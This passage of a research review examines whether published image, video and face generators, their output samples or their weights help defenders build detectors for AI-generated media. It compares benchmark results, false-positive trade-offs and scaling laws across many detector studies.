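BlenD was trained without deepfakes, but its developers used them to choose the final version, keeping the model with the highest AUC on a validation set that included 4,474 fake videos. Those videos came from four datasets that also supplied four of the 15 tests, though no video was used in both. The design also depends on knowing that face-swapping tools finish by blending. Defenders can learn this from a paper or from the tools' code, so BlenD still relies on information that others published.

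It is harder to tell how much SaySee relies on fakes. Its text names 18 generators, which could help it detect their images, but when Xu and colleagues removed the names, the mean AUC before See's correction fell only from 98.0 to 97.7 with MoE-ViE and from 96.3 to 96.1 with PE-Core. Among generators released since 2024, those on the list were also no easier to detect. With MoE-ViE, the 32 listed generators had a mean AUC of 97.4, compared with 98.7 for the 11 others.

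Xu and colleagues set the detector's cut-off using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. They also tried setting it from real images alone, at the score that 95% of a reference set fell below. With MoE-ViE, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of real and generated images classified correctly) was then between 92.0% and 93.6%, compared with 93.7% at the original cut-off.

For operators, the main drawback of the change would be more false positives. On in-the-wild images, the false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 7.6% when the reference set included photographs from social platforms, and to as much as 18.6% when it did not. Real images can therefore replace fakes at this stage if they resemble the images the detector will process.

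The most important question is whether the vision-language model needed fakes. Xu and colleagues tried the same sentences with CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, and got a mean AUC of 55.7, barely better than guessing. The full set of Say descriptions did no better, at 54.7. The ability to tell real images from generated ones therefore comes from the newer models, which Xu and colleagues suggest may have been trained on more AI images in pretraining, the initial training on data from the web. SimplicityPrevails explains its own results in the same way.

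The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with CLIP does not prove it, because PE-Core and MoE-ViE are also more powerful models. A better test would train the same model twice, with and without the AI images in its data, which Xu and colleagues did not do.

The test also covered *unseen generators*, those whose images were not in a model's training data. PE-Core came out in April 2025, so its pretraining cannot have included images from the 19 generators in the test that appeared in the second half of 2025 or in 2026. On these 19, SaySee with PE-Core had a mean AUC of 94.1, compared with 98.7 on earlier generators, while SimplicityPrevails had 85.5, compared with 96.5. PE-Core had evidently learned something more general than the marks of particular generators. However, some of the 19, such as FLUX.2, are successors to models whose images were already in circulation, so PE-Core's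 pretraining may have included similar images.

If pretraining is the explanation, published generators helped make SaySee possible, though no developer planned it. People posted generated images online, often with captions saying how they had made them, and companies and laboratories collected both as training data for vision models. A paid service works as well as downloadable weights for this purpose, and many of the images came from Midjourney, which sells access to its generator. But defenders have to wait until somebody trains the next vision model, and existing models become outdated in the meantime, as the table shows.

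Xu and colleagues had to test their sentences on images they knew to be fake to learn that the sentences work with PE-Core and fail with CLIP. An operator who wants to know whether SaySee still works on next year's generators will need samples from those generators too.

### Learning from samples

Most detectors learn from labeled samples, such as the GPT-2 output that OpenAI published in 2019. A generator often leaves the same faint pattern in everything it produces, and researchers know what causes this pattern in some image generators.

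Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, traced one such pattern to the way generators enlarge images. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time, which enlarge a small grid of numbers in steps. A common way to double the grid's size is to insert a zero after every value and smooth the result with a learned filter. Before smoothing, a flat gray row of 5, 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, which alternates at every pixel. If the filter does not fully smooth this out, the image keeps a trace of fine texture that a camera would not have produced.

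The same thing happens to any row of pixels. The Fourier transform measures how strongly a row varies at each frequency, from slow changes to pixel-by-pixel alternation. For a row of N values *a*<sub>j</sub>, the strength at frequency *k* is

Σ *a*<sub>j</sub> e^(−2πi·jk/N), for *k* from 0 to N − 1.

After doubling, the original values sit at the even positions 2j of a row with 2N places, and the zeros add nothing. The strength at frequency *k* is therefore

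Σ *a*<sub>j</sub> e^(−2πi·2jk/2N) = Σ *a*<sub>j</sub> e^(−2πi·jk/N), for *k* from 0 to 2N − 1.

The formula for the spectrum is unchanged, but the frequency index *k* now runs twice as far, so the spectrum of the small image appears twice in the large one. The extra copy is false fine detail. Removing it requires a large filter, but generators commonly used filters of only 3 by 3 pixels.

The other common method fills each gap with the average of its neighbors, which causes the opposite problem of too little fine detail in the enlarged image. For example, a row of 0, 10, 0, 10 becomes 0, 5, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10, 5, which no longer alternates from pixel to pixel.

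To turn this into a detector, Durall and colleagues computed each image's Fourier transform, reduced it to a single curve from coarse to fine detail, and gave the curve to a simple classifier. After training on few labeled examples, the classifier identified generated faces with up to 100% accuracy on public benchmarks. Sorting the curves into two groups without labels also worked almost perfectly.

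They also showed that a developer can remove the trace by penalizing the generator during training whenever the curve departs from that of real images, and by putting three larger filters after the last enlargement. The generated images then had nearly the same spectrum as real ones. The change also made training more stable and improved the pictures, so even developers who aren't trying to evade detectors have a reason to adopt it. Anyone who publishes how a detector works should expect some traces to disappear in this way.

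Training on samples can also teach a detector patterns unrelated to generators. In many training sets the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files, so a classifier can score well by telling the formats apart. Xu and colleagues retrained parts of MoE-ViE on such a set. The resulting detector had an AUC of 98.5 on a test set with the same difference in formats, but it caught only 1.2% of generated images in JPEG format. Of ten published detectors they tested for the problem, eight lost or gained 6 to 36 points depending on which format the real and generated images had. Defenders can reduce the problem with little effort by compressing the generated images in the same way as the real ones.

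### How many samples are enough?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, thought that no detector would keep up with new generators unaided, so they designed one that adapts to a new generator from a handful of its images. Fleet is first trained on about 144,000 images, with fakes from two older generators. Its internal features are divided into eight groups, and a second network, which receives only the image's fine detail, sets the weight of each group. During training, a penalty pushes the detector to rely on different groups for real and generated images. The penalty is the sum, over all groups, of the average weight for real images times the average weight for generated ones. With two groups, for example, the penalty is 0.5 if both kinds of image have weights of (0.5, 0.5), but 0.18 if real images have (0.9, 0.1) and generated ones have (0.1, 0.9).

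Images from a new generator tend to activate the groups meant for real images, so Fleet misses them. To correct this, Wang and colleagues train Fleet on up to ten of the new images and add a penalty for using the wrong groups. They also retrain it on 1,000 older images so that it does not forget what it learned earlier. Each update took about half an hour on eight graphics cards.

Wang and colleagues tested Fleet on 64 generators, adapting it to each one separately. PLM, the best detector that received no new samples, caught 76.6% of the generated images. Fleet caught 76.1% after one sample from each generator, 84.2% after five and 88.2% after ten. For Seedream 4.0, a commercial image generator, ten samples raised detection from 20.4% to 73.1%.

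PLM's average masks large differences between generators. On a smaller benchmark, it caught 99.8% of images from the open model SDXL but only 0.2% of those from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Fleet caught 98.7% of the DALL-E 3 images after ten samples, but its false positive rate across the 64 generators was about 3%, against 0.2% for PLM.

In tests on eight generators, Fleet caught 91.0% of fakes, while an ordinary model that Wang and colleagues updated with the same samples caught 86.1%. Most of the gain seems to come from having any samples at all, with Fleet's special design accounting for the rest.

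Ten images are easy to get from a generator that anyone can use. Of the 64 generators in the test, Wang and colleagues ran 21 on their own machines, reached 16 through commercial services and took images from the other 27 out of existing collections. They needed weights only for the 21 they ran themselves, and only to produce images. Samples are much harder to get from a generator that an attacker built in private or altered after downloading. Defenders must then recognize some of the attacker's fakes by other means before Fleet can learn from them. Wang and colleagues also tested only fully generated images, so it is unclear how well the method would work on edited photographs or swapped faces.

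### What do the weights add?

Researchers who have a generator's weights can run an existing image through it and compare the result with the original. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a component called an autoencoder converts to and from pixels. An image produced by a particular autoencoder comes out almost unchanged when it is passed through again, while a photograph loses some detail.

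AEROBLADE, which Jonas Ricker and two colleagues published in 2024, uses the size of this loss as its score and needs no training. DIRE, from 2023, adds noise to an image and restores it with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in steps. It then trains a classifier on the difference between the original and the restored version.

A reconstruction method works best when the defender has the same autoencoder as the attacker, or a closely related one. Xu and colleagues ran AEROBLADE with the autoencoders of two versions of Stable Diffusion and of another open model, Kandinsky 2.1. Its AUC was 90.3 on a collection of images from the Stable Diffusion family, but 51.8 on a 2026 collection with images from FLUX.2, Gemini 3 Pro Image and other recent systems. Its mean AUC over all 24 collections was 70.8, far below SaySee's 98.2. This kind of detector has little to compare when a company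 keeps its weights private.

Weights can also be used to make better training data. The detector DDA learned from ordinary photographs and copies of them that had passed through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the same JPEG compression on both. Each pair shows the same scene in the same format, so the classifier cannot rely on differences in content or format. In tests by Xu and colleagues, DDA had a mean AUC of 97.0 on standard benchmarks, 90.3 on in-the-wild data and 79.1 on the latest generators. Xu and colleagues object that a reconstructed photograph differs from an image generated from scratch, and that the detector also learns the artifacts of the one autoencoder used to train it. DDA is still a good example of a benefit that samples alone cannot provide.

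The strongest evidence for releasing weights came from research on text. Zellers and colleagues further trained the weights of Grover, a text generator, to distinguish its articles from human ones. The resulting detector far outperformed the other detectors. A likely reason is that a model able to write such text has already learned the patterns that distinguish it from human writing. Some later detectors use a model's probability estimates to identify generated text.

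Grover's result shows that the generator's weights can help a detector, but not that a detector needs them. OpenAI built its GPT-2 detector by training Facebook's RoBERTa, rather than GPT-2 itself, on samples of GPT-2's output. The detection methods OpenAI surveyed in 2019 were about as accurate as Grover's detector, though they were tested on different texts. SaySee uses no generator's weights, yet it does better on images than the reconstruction methods.

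The table lists the minimum that someone must publish before defenders can build each detector. It leaves out watermarks, the hidden signals that a developer can add to a generator's output, because they depend on the developer's cooperation rather than public access to the model.

| Method | What it takes from generators | Least publication that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| SaySee | Probably, AI images with captions in the vision-language model's pretraining data; fakes for testing | A paid service whose users post their images |
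| BlenD | Knowledge that face-swapping tools blend; fake videos for choosing the final version | A paper and output samples |
| Spectrum classifier of Durall and colleagues | Images from the generator, or from one that enlarges images in the same way | Output samples |
| Fleet | Many older fakes and up to ten images from the new generator | Output samples or a paid service |
| DDA | An autoencoder to copy photographs | Part of one generator's weights |
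| DIRE | A diffusion model to restore images; fakes for training | One generator's weights and output samples |
| AEROBLADE | The autoencoder of the attacker's generator, or a close relative | Part of that generator's weights |
| Grover's detector | The generator as a starting point; its articles for training | The generator's full weights |

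## Do image and video detectors built on older generators catch newer ones?

Publishing a generator helps catch fakes from later generators only if detectors trained on its output also work on generators they haven't seen, an ability researchers call *cross-generator generalization*. SaySee's strongest competitor, trained on images from 2022, did steadily worse on newer generators. Those results came mostly from test collections, and detectors do worse on the compressed, cropped and reposted images that platforms and newsrooms deal with.

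### Three years of fakes on X

The social network X lets users attach "Community Notes" to posts they consider misleading. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used these notes to build CONVEX, a collection of more than 150,000 posts with misleading images or videos. They sorted the posts into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned (authentic pictures presented in a false context) by searching the notes for telltale phrases and having Gemma 3, a Google model that accepts images, classify each post.

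The detector test used all 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned images from the same years. It compared three specialized detectors, SPAI, RINE and B-Free, with three general-purpose models that can answer questions about pictures, all without further training. One of the researchers had helped develop SPAI and RINE, so those two were not tested by a rival group.

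RINE caught 74.7% of the AI-generated images from the first half of 2023 but 39.3% of those from the second half of 2025. B-Free fell from 70.7% to 41.7% between the same periods, although it came out only in 2025. False positive rates stayed roughly level. RINE's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 54.0%, four points above chance. The general-purpose models declined less, with Gemma 3 falling from 82.2% to 62.2% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 61.1% to 45.7%.

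Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to the change in generators, and the steady false positive rates support this explanation. If X had begun to compress pictures more heavily, for example, authentic images would probably have become harder to judge too. But the test cannot show which generators caused the decline, because only about one in ten notes on AI-generated images names a specific AI model, and the images from late 2025 probably include some from older generators.

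The labels are imperfect too. The team agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels in a sample of images it checked by hand. Even if the other 9% were all authentic photographs, correcting for them would raise B-Free's overall true positive rate only from 52.7% to about 55%. A larger worry is that Gemma 3 helped to label the images and was then tested on them, with the highest true positive rate of the six. Its labels drew on the notes as well as the pictures, but its score may still be too high. The test also leaves out any fake so convincing that nobody wrote a note about it.

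### How many flags would be right?

Half the images in this test were synthetic, as were 66% of the images that B-Free flagged. Most streams of images contain a far smaller share of fakes, so the last column of the table shows what would happen if 1% of images were synthetic and each system kept its average rates from the test.

| System | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flags that would be right if 1% of images were synthetic |
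|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 70.2% | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 3.6% |

If 1% of a million images were synthetic, B-Free would flag 5,272 of the 10,000 fakes and about 275,300 of the 990,000 authentic images. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged images would be fakes, compared with 1 in 100 images picked at random. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 27.8% to about 0.5% without B-Free missing any more fakes.

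The real share of correct flags might be higher. Miscaptioned pictures are an unusual kind of authentic image, often old and reposted many times, and B-Free may flag ordinary snapshots less often. At SaySee's rates on images found online, about 27 in 100 flags would be correct.

### New detectors, old examples

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on a chosen set of recent generators, whereas CONVEX covers what people happened to post. Its benchmark has 126,600 images from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and an equal number of authentic images on similar subjects. Both sets have the same image sizes and JPEG format, and neither includes metadata.

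Ding and colleagues first ran 15 detectors with the weights that their developers had published. None exceeded 55.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Most classified nearly every image as authentic. AIDE and SAFE, both from 2025, caught only 0.1% and 0.2% of the generated images. Moving the cut-off would not have fixed this. The best detector's average precision, which does not depend on the cut-off, was 59.2%, and guessing scores about 50% here.

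Four of the 15 detectors came out in 2026, and none of them scored above 50.1%. A detector's age therefore seems to matter less than the age of its training images. One common training set has 144,000 images and is built around ProGAN, a generator from 2018, and Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. The 15 detectors did not include SaySee or SimplicityPrevails, which do considerably better on recent generators.

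Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, had already found a similar collapse on material from 2024. They worked with TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit site where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit suspicious media. The collection includes 1,975 images and 45 hours of video, which a team of seven labeled by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation. On average, the AUC of open-source detectors was 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on the academic test sets that their developers had used. NPR, an image detector, fell from 0.98 to 0.53. (The scores given for the three video detectors imply a smaller average drop, of about 41%.)

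New generators explain only part of that drop. TrueMedia's users tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, so both the fakes and the authentic items were harder than usual. Many of the academic video test sets also contained only face manipulations, whereas TrueMedia's users submitted altered objects and places too.

### What samples of the new generators restore

Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5% of their benchmark, or 12,660 images. Half of these were generated, about 240 per generator. They also trained their own small detector, MAFDNet, which combines clues from texture, color and the frequency spectrum. The table shows some of the results on the remaining 95%.

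| Detector | Year | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after | True positive rate after | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND | 2020 | 52.8% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 16.9% |
| FreqNet | 2024 | 55.4% | 67.2% | 61.1% | 26.6% |
| AIDE | 2025 | 49.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 13.9% |
| SAFE | 2025 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 56.2% | 40.5% |
| BSF | 2026 | 50.0% | 56.1% | 75.8% | 63.5% |
| LTD | 2026 | 50.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 23.6% |
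| MAFDNet | 2026 | (new) | 88.5% | 87.3% | 10.3% |

Training on samples from the new generators restored much of the lost performance, at least for some designs. AIDE went from catching almost none of the fakes to 88% of them, so its architecture was not the obstacle. Even CNND, a design from 2020, recovered. SAFE and BSF hardly did, which suggests that the clues they rely on are weak in current images.

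But the detectors were retrained and tested on the same 26 generators. A defender could match those conditions only by collecting a few hundred images from every generator in use. Ding and colleagues also ran the detectors on two outside collections. MAFDNet's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 69.8% on DailyBench, which covers seven recent generators, and to 68.3% on images the Fleet team gathered from 37 generators. It wrongly flagged 47% of the authentic images in the Fleet collection. LTD flagged 94% of DailyBench's fakes, but also 90% of its authentic images.

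Unseen generators do not seem to be the main cause of this fall. DailyBench and AIGI-26 share several generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and GPT Image 2, and MAFDNet was more accurate on two unseen generators, FLUX.1 (74.0%) and Qwen-Image-2512 (81.6%), than on DailyBench as a whole. On seven unseen generators in the Fleet images, its accuracy ranged from 65.6% to 72.5%, close to its average there. The detector had probably learned something about how one team chose and processed its pictures. Slight processing can also hide the clues it uses. Blurring the images by about one pixel cut its accuracy on AIGI-26 from 88% to 60%. Defenders therefore benefit most from samples that look like the images they will have to judge, and images from a newly released generator may not look like them.

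Chandra and colleagues also retrained their detectors on 60% of their own collection, with mixed results. The best video detector reached 75% accuracy, but the three image detectors reached only 61% to 69%, compared with 82% for the best commercial product. The researchers concluded that the field might need new kinds of model.

*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025), by three graduate students at Georgia Tech, disputes this for images. It revisits UFD, which adds a single trained layer to a general vision model. In the original test, UFD labelled every image fake, so its 63% accuracy was worthless. (By the students' count, always answering "fake" scores 61%.) The students retrained the whole vision model instead of only the last layer, and did so more slowly. Their best versions reached 81% on the 789 images held back for testing,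 which are too few to distinguish that score from the commercial product's 82%.

The students' tuning results are a reason for caution about such comparisons in general. In one series of runs, changing only the learning rate, the size of the steps by which a model adjusts its weights, moved the same model's accuracy on a small validation set between 60.7% and 83.8%. Some reported failures of older designs may therefore come from hasty retraining. But the students' reply does not show that older detectors work without retraining, because they trained on images from the same sources and the same year as those in the test.

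### Detectors that lose less

Some newer detectors lose much less performance on unseen generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents FOX, a slightly adapted version of the general vision model DINOv3. Of FOX's 360,000 synthetic training images, 98% came from a single generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 14 unseen generators, it had a mean AUC of 97.4.

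The team also tested FOX on 33 generators grouped by release date. For comparison, they retrained four other detectors on the same images. The table shows FOX and three of those four. The scores in the first column are calculated from the published group averages, so they may be off by about 0.2.

| Detector | Mean AUC on 12 generators released by June 2024 | Mean AUC on 14 released after December 2024 |
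|---|---|---|
| FOX | 98.4 | 93.4 |
| DINO-MAC | 97.6 | 85.6 |
| B-Free, retrained | 93.5 | 88.8 |
| RINE, retrained | 84.9 | 83.7 |

FOX and DINO-MAC both build on DINOv3 and do almost equally well on older generators, but DINO-MAC loses 12 points on newer ones and FOX loses five. RINE loses only one point, but it scores much lower on the older ones. A detector's results on older generators are a poor guide to how much it will lose on newer ones.

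The FOX team ran into the same problem during training. Like BlenD's developers, they chose the final version by testing candidates on held-out images. When those images came from the training collection, every version looked nearly perfect, with an AUC of 99.4 or more. The version they chose this way scored 95.0 on five unseen generators, worse than the 98.8 of a version whose vision model they had not adapted. When they instead used Chameleon, a separate collection released in 2024, the chosen version scored 99.7. Even for a detector trained almost entirely on one generator, the developers therefore needed labeled fakes from elsewhere to know when to stop training.

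FOX's average also obscures a nearly complete failure on FLUX.2 Klein, where its AUC was 53.6, barely better than guessing. One low score hardly changes a mean over 33 generators, but someone trying to evade detection needs only one generator that FOX fails to detect.

It's also unclear how well FOX would work on X. The authentic images in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test came from five standard research collections. In that test, the published version of B-Free had a mean AUC of 93.3 on the 14 unseen generators, but on CONVEX it caught only about half of the fakes and flagged more than a quarter of the authentic pictures. FOX withstands compression and resizing better than the detectors the team compared it with, which should help, but nobody has run it on CONVEX.

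### When only the cut-off fails

A detector can be poorly calibrated for a new generator's images and still rank them well against human-made ones. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, showed this in a controlled test on art. They trained five detectors on human paintings and on images from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each detector, they chose the cut-off that worked best on held-out images of the same kinds and kept it fixed, as an operator might.

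The test set consisted of 10,000 other human paintings and 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer generator with a different architecture. To keep the subjects alike, the team generated each image from a text description of a human painting. The best detector, built on CLIP, caught 56.8% of the new images, down from 99.7% of the older generators' images. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.2%, and its AUC was still 0.966.

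The other four detectors did worse, missing up to 58% of the new images. On average, the five detectors caught 76% of the imitations of ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints) but only 34% of those in the style of realism. Detectors may therefore be weakest on images that people could mistake for records of real events.

The CLIP detector flagged so few real images as fake that an operator with a modest set of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 could lower its cut-off and catch many of the generated images it had missed, without retraining it. This is one of the clearest ways access to a new generator helps defenders.

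FOX has the same weakness with Adobe's Firefly, an image generator from 2023. Its AUC was 90.0, but its accuracy was 58.7% at the fixed cut-off of 0.5. Resetting the cut-off would not have fixed the older detectors in AIGI-26, because they also no longer reliably scored generated images above real ones. The generators in AIGI-26 were further removed from the training images, which may be why.

### Video

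There is far less evidence on video than on still images. Chrysidis and colleagues collected about 86,000 notes on posts with videos, but ran detectors only on the images. The FOX test includes 557 still images from OpenAI's Sora 2 and 1,000 from Google's Veo 3, two leading video generators of 2025. FOX averaged 93.4 on the group that includes both. Tests on still images can't show whether a detector would detect errors in movement or give consistent results from frame to frame.

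For whole videos, the most useful results come from Chandra and colleagues, whose 2024 material predates both of those systems. Two of the three open-source video detectors they tested, GenConViT and FTCN, were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, such as the first Sora, than on other videos. Retraining on a collection that included other diffusion videos narrowed the gap to 5.4%, so, as with images, examples of the new kind of fake fixed most of that particular weakness.

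Retraining helped less with partial fakes. Afterward, accuracy was still about 17% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 35% lower on videos manipulated outside the face, such as by altering an object or the background. Chandra and colleagues trace this to the detectors' design, which assumes that a fake is fake throughout and that the evidence is in the face. The same assumption limits BlenD, which looks for pasted faces. More training samples will not help much if a detector does not examine the part of the video that was altered.

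### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors can update them whenever a new generator appears, so they should have an advantage over researchers who publish a detector once. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, all available in December 2024, and had agreed not to reveal which model got which score. The best image detector reached 82% accuracy and the best video detector 78%. Both fell below the team's estimate of at least 90% for trained human analysts.

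A retrained open-source video detector came within three points of the best product, so the team suspected that the companies' advantage was due mainly to their training data. If so, that advantage depends on continual access to new fakes, which large vendors can get from their customers or by paying for generators.

The best commercial image detector was better than its accuracy suggests, because it rarely flagged authentic images. It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Given the mix of images in the collection, its false positive rate must have been around 1%. If 1% of images were synthetic, about two in five of the images it flagged would be fake, compared with one in 50 for B-Free in CONVEX. This comparison is loose because the two tests used different images. Also, 759 authentic images are too few to measure a 1% false positive rate precisely.

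*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) compared 36 systems on the same 100 images, chosen for difficulty. Five were commercial services, including Hive and Reality Defender, seven were general-purpose models that accept images, and 24 were open-source detectors. The commercial services had the best median result, followed by the general-purpose models. Most open-source detectors did worse, though the best of them ranked images better than any of the general-purpose models.

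Some of the systems that ranked images best also made poor decisions at their default cut-off. Accuracy would have misled buyers too, because 79 of the 100 images were fake and a system that always answered "fake" would score 79%. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives such a system a score of zero. The test included only 21 authentic images, so one extra mistake on them changes the false positive rate by almost five points, and a buyer cannot use the test to estimate how many flags would be wrong.

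## How much does each further generator in the training data help?

Detectors that fail on new generators often recover once their developers retrain them on samples from those generators. But defenders already hold images from thousands of generators, so a company that publishes another one to help detection has to show that its samples would add something new. How much they add depends largely on how closely the new generator resembles those already in the training data.

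### Adding generators in order of release

In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues at Adobe (2023) collected about 570,000 images from 14 generators dating from June 2020 to March 2023. They trained a simple classifier on images from the oldest generator and tested it on all 14. They then added the other generators to the training data one at a time, in order of release, retraining the classifier and testing it on all 14 after each addition.

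Six of the generators were closed products: DALL-E 2, four versions of Midjourney, and Adobe's own Firefly. The team took DALL-E 2 images from Reddit and Midjourney images from Discord, so a defender could have collected similar images without access to the models' weights.

The detector soon learned to rank images from generators it had not seen. It reached an AUC of 0.98 or above on at least nine of the 13 generators after the first before training on any of their images. It did much worse at classifying images with a fixed cut-off. On GLIDE, the third generator, it had a perfect AUC but caught only 15% of the images. It still missed many images from Firefly, the last generator, after training on all 13 before it.

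Some additions helped far more than others. Latent Diffusion, the fourth generator, removes noise from a compressed version of the picture instead of from the pixels. Adding it improved detection of its direct descendants, including Stable Diffusion, and also of Midjourney, whose design is secret. Adding Midjourney's third version similarly improved detection of its fourth and fifth. Samples from the first member of a family therefore helped more than samples from later members, because the detector could already rank the later ones.

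The experiment cannot separate the effect of having more generators from the effect of having those particular ones, because the order of release fixed both. Epstein and colleagues also found that performance fell on generators released further in the future, and the tests on X and on recent benchmarks have since confirmed this.

### More generators, the same number of images

Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, separated the effect of the number of generators from that of the number of images. They gathered 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. They downloaded 4,763 of the generators automatically from Hugging Face, in order of popularity, and took about 400 images from each. Nearly all of these were latent diffusion models, and many were hobbyists' adaptations of Stable Diffusion. They chose another 19 by hand to cover different types, including GANs, diffusion models that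 work directly on pixels, and an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece. They kept the remaining 21, including 11 commercial models, for testing.

For the main experiment they trained each detector on 100,000 images from between 3 and 3,333 of the downloaded models. A detector therefore saw up to 33,000 images from each generator when there were 3, but only about 30 from each when there were 3,333. They repeated each setting with ten random selections.

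Detection performance rose steadily with the number of generators and began to flatten beyond about 1,000. Every generator in the training data was a latent diffusion model, but performance also rose on GANs and pixel-based models, where the gain was largest. Park and Owens suggest that each adaptation brings its own subjects, image processing or small design changes. A detector trained on many such differences is less likely to mistake one of them for a sign that an image is fake.

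Adding images did not make up for having fewer generators. In a second experiment, the benefit of extra images leveled off at about 27,000, and a detector trained on 1,000 random generators beat one trained on the ten most popular at every training-set size. The gap was larger in accuracy than in average precision, so variety may especially improve calibration.

To compare variants with new types, the pair tested three detectors on commercial generators. A detector trained on the 19 hand-picked models did about as well as one trained on all 4,763 downloaded variants, though the hand-picked set had fewer than half as many images. A detector trained on both sets did better still. One hand-picked generator was probably worth about 50 variants. The ratio between the two sets is 250 to one, but the benefit of adding variants levels off near 1,000. Even the lower figure is rough, because each hand-picked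 model supplied about 100 times as many images as each variant.

Training on many generators helps little if they are unlike the ones the detector is tested on. Park and Owens applied their training procedure to RED140, an earlier collection of 140 generators such as GANs and variational autoencoders (an early type of image generator). The resulting detector correctly classified 56.2% of images in a test on 21 generators it had not seen in training. A detector trained on only eight generators, mostly diffusion models like those in the test, reached 81.8%, and Park and Owens' own detector reached 89.2%. The detector trained on eight generators had ten times as many images as the one trained on 140 and used a different underlying model, so the choice of generators may not explain the whole gap. But the leveling-off at 27,000 images suggests that the number of images explains little of it.

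Park and Owens consider the error rates of even the best of these detectors too high for many critical uses. They did not intend their dataset for training detectors to use directly on images found online.

### A formula for the next method

*Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact estimate for face deepfakes. The researchers built ScaleDF, a collection of 5.8 million real face images from 51 existing datasets (which they call domains) and 8.8 million fakes made with 102 methods, including face swapping, animating a portrait and generating a face from scratch. They trained on 88 methods and 46 domains, then tested on the rest and on six older benchmarks from other teams.

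They trained the same model on random selections of 11 to 64 methods, ten times at each size, and averaged the results over the seven test sets. The error followed a power law:

1 − AUC = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of methods in the training data, and 1 − AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random real image as more likely to be fake than a random fake one. The fitted constants were A = 0.618 and α = 0.375. With all 88 methods, the formula gives 1 − AUC = 0.618 × 88^(−0.375) = 0.115, or an AUC of 0.885. The measured AUC was 0.886.

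To halve the error, a defender must multiply N by some number k such that

A × (kN)^(−α) = ½ × A × N^(−α), so k = 2^(1/α) = 2^(1/0.375) ≈ 6.3.

Halving the error from its level at 88 methods would therefore take about 560 methods, or some 470 more. The number needed to halve the error grows in proportion to the number defenders already have, so each further method helps less. The table shows the formula's predictions.

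| Methods in the training data | Predicted AUC | Gain in AUC from one more method |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.749 | 0.0081 |
| 22 | 0.806 | 0.0032 |
| 44 | 0.850 | 0.0013 |
| 88 | 0.885 | 0.0005 |
| 560 | 0.942 | 0.00004 |

The twelfth method adds about 16 times as much as the eighty-ninth. The last row extrapolates to almost nine times the largest selection used to fit the curve, so it shows only the rough size of the task. Wang, Cai and colleagues estimate that an AUC of 0.95 takes about 700 methods, but their published constants imply about 820. They caution that the constants depend on their model and data.

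Adding domains of real images helped more than adding generators. The error also fell as a power law in the number of real domains, with α = 0.476, so halving it takes only 4.3 times as many, or about 200 instead of 46. Collecting real images doesn't require anyone to publish a generator. Yermakov and colleagues trained BlenD on real faces from ScaleDF and none of its fakes. Older collections show the same pattern. A detector trained on ForgeryNet, which has 15 deepfake methods and four real domains, did better on four of five shared tests than one trained on DF40, which has 40 methods but only one real domain for training.

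Variety accounted for nearly all of the improvement here too. When the team kept every method but discarded nine-tenths of the fake images, the AUC fell only from 0.886 to 0.876. The curve they fitted for the total number of images levels off at an error of 0.112, so with these 88 methods and 46 domains, even unlimited images would not raise the AUC above about 0.888. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) sets up a similar experiment for synthetic speech.

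The power law describes an average method drawn at random, and particular methods can matter much more. Wang, Cai and colleagues removed FaceForensics++ from the training data, which took away one real domain and four old methods. The two formulas predict that this would lower AUC by about 0.003, but the mean AUC fell by 0.017, more than five times as much. Nearly all the loss was on older benchmarks. On Celeb-DF, a face-swapping test from 2020, AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.868, while on the newer DF40 it only fell from 0.980 to 0.978. The training data still included more than 80 other methods, but they did not make up for the loss of four that resembled the ones in the older benchmarks.

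The team concludes that detectors trained in this simple way may not generalize to totally different future methods. A defender cannot know which of today's generators will resemble next year's.

### When more data did not help

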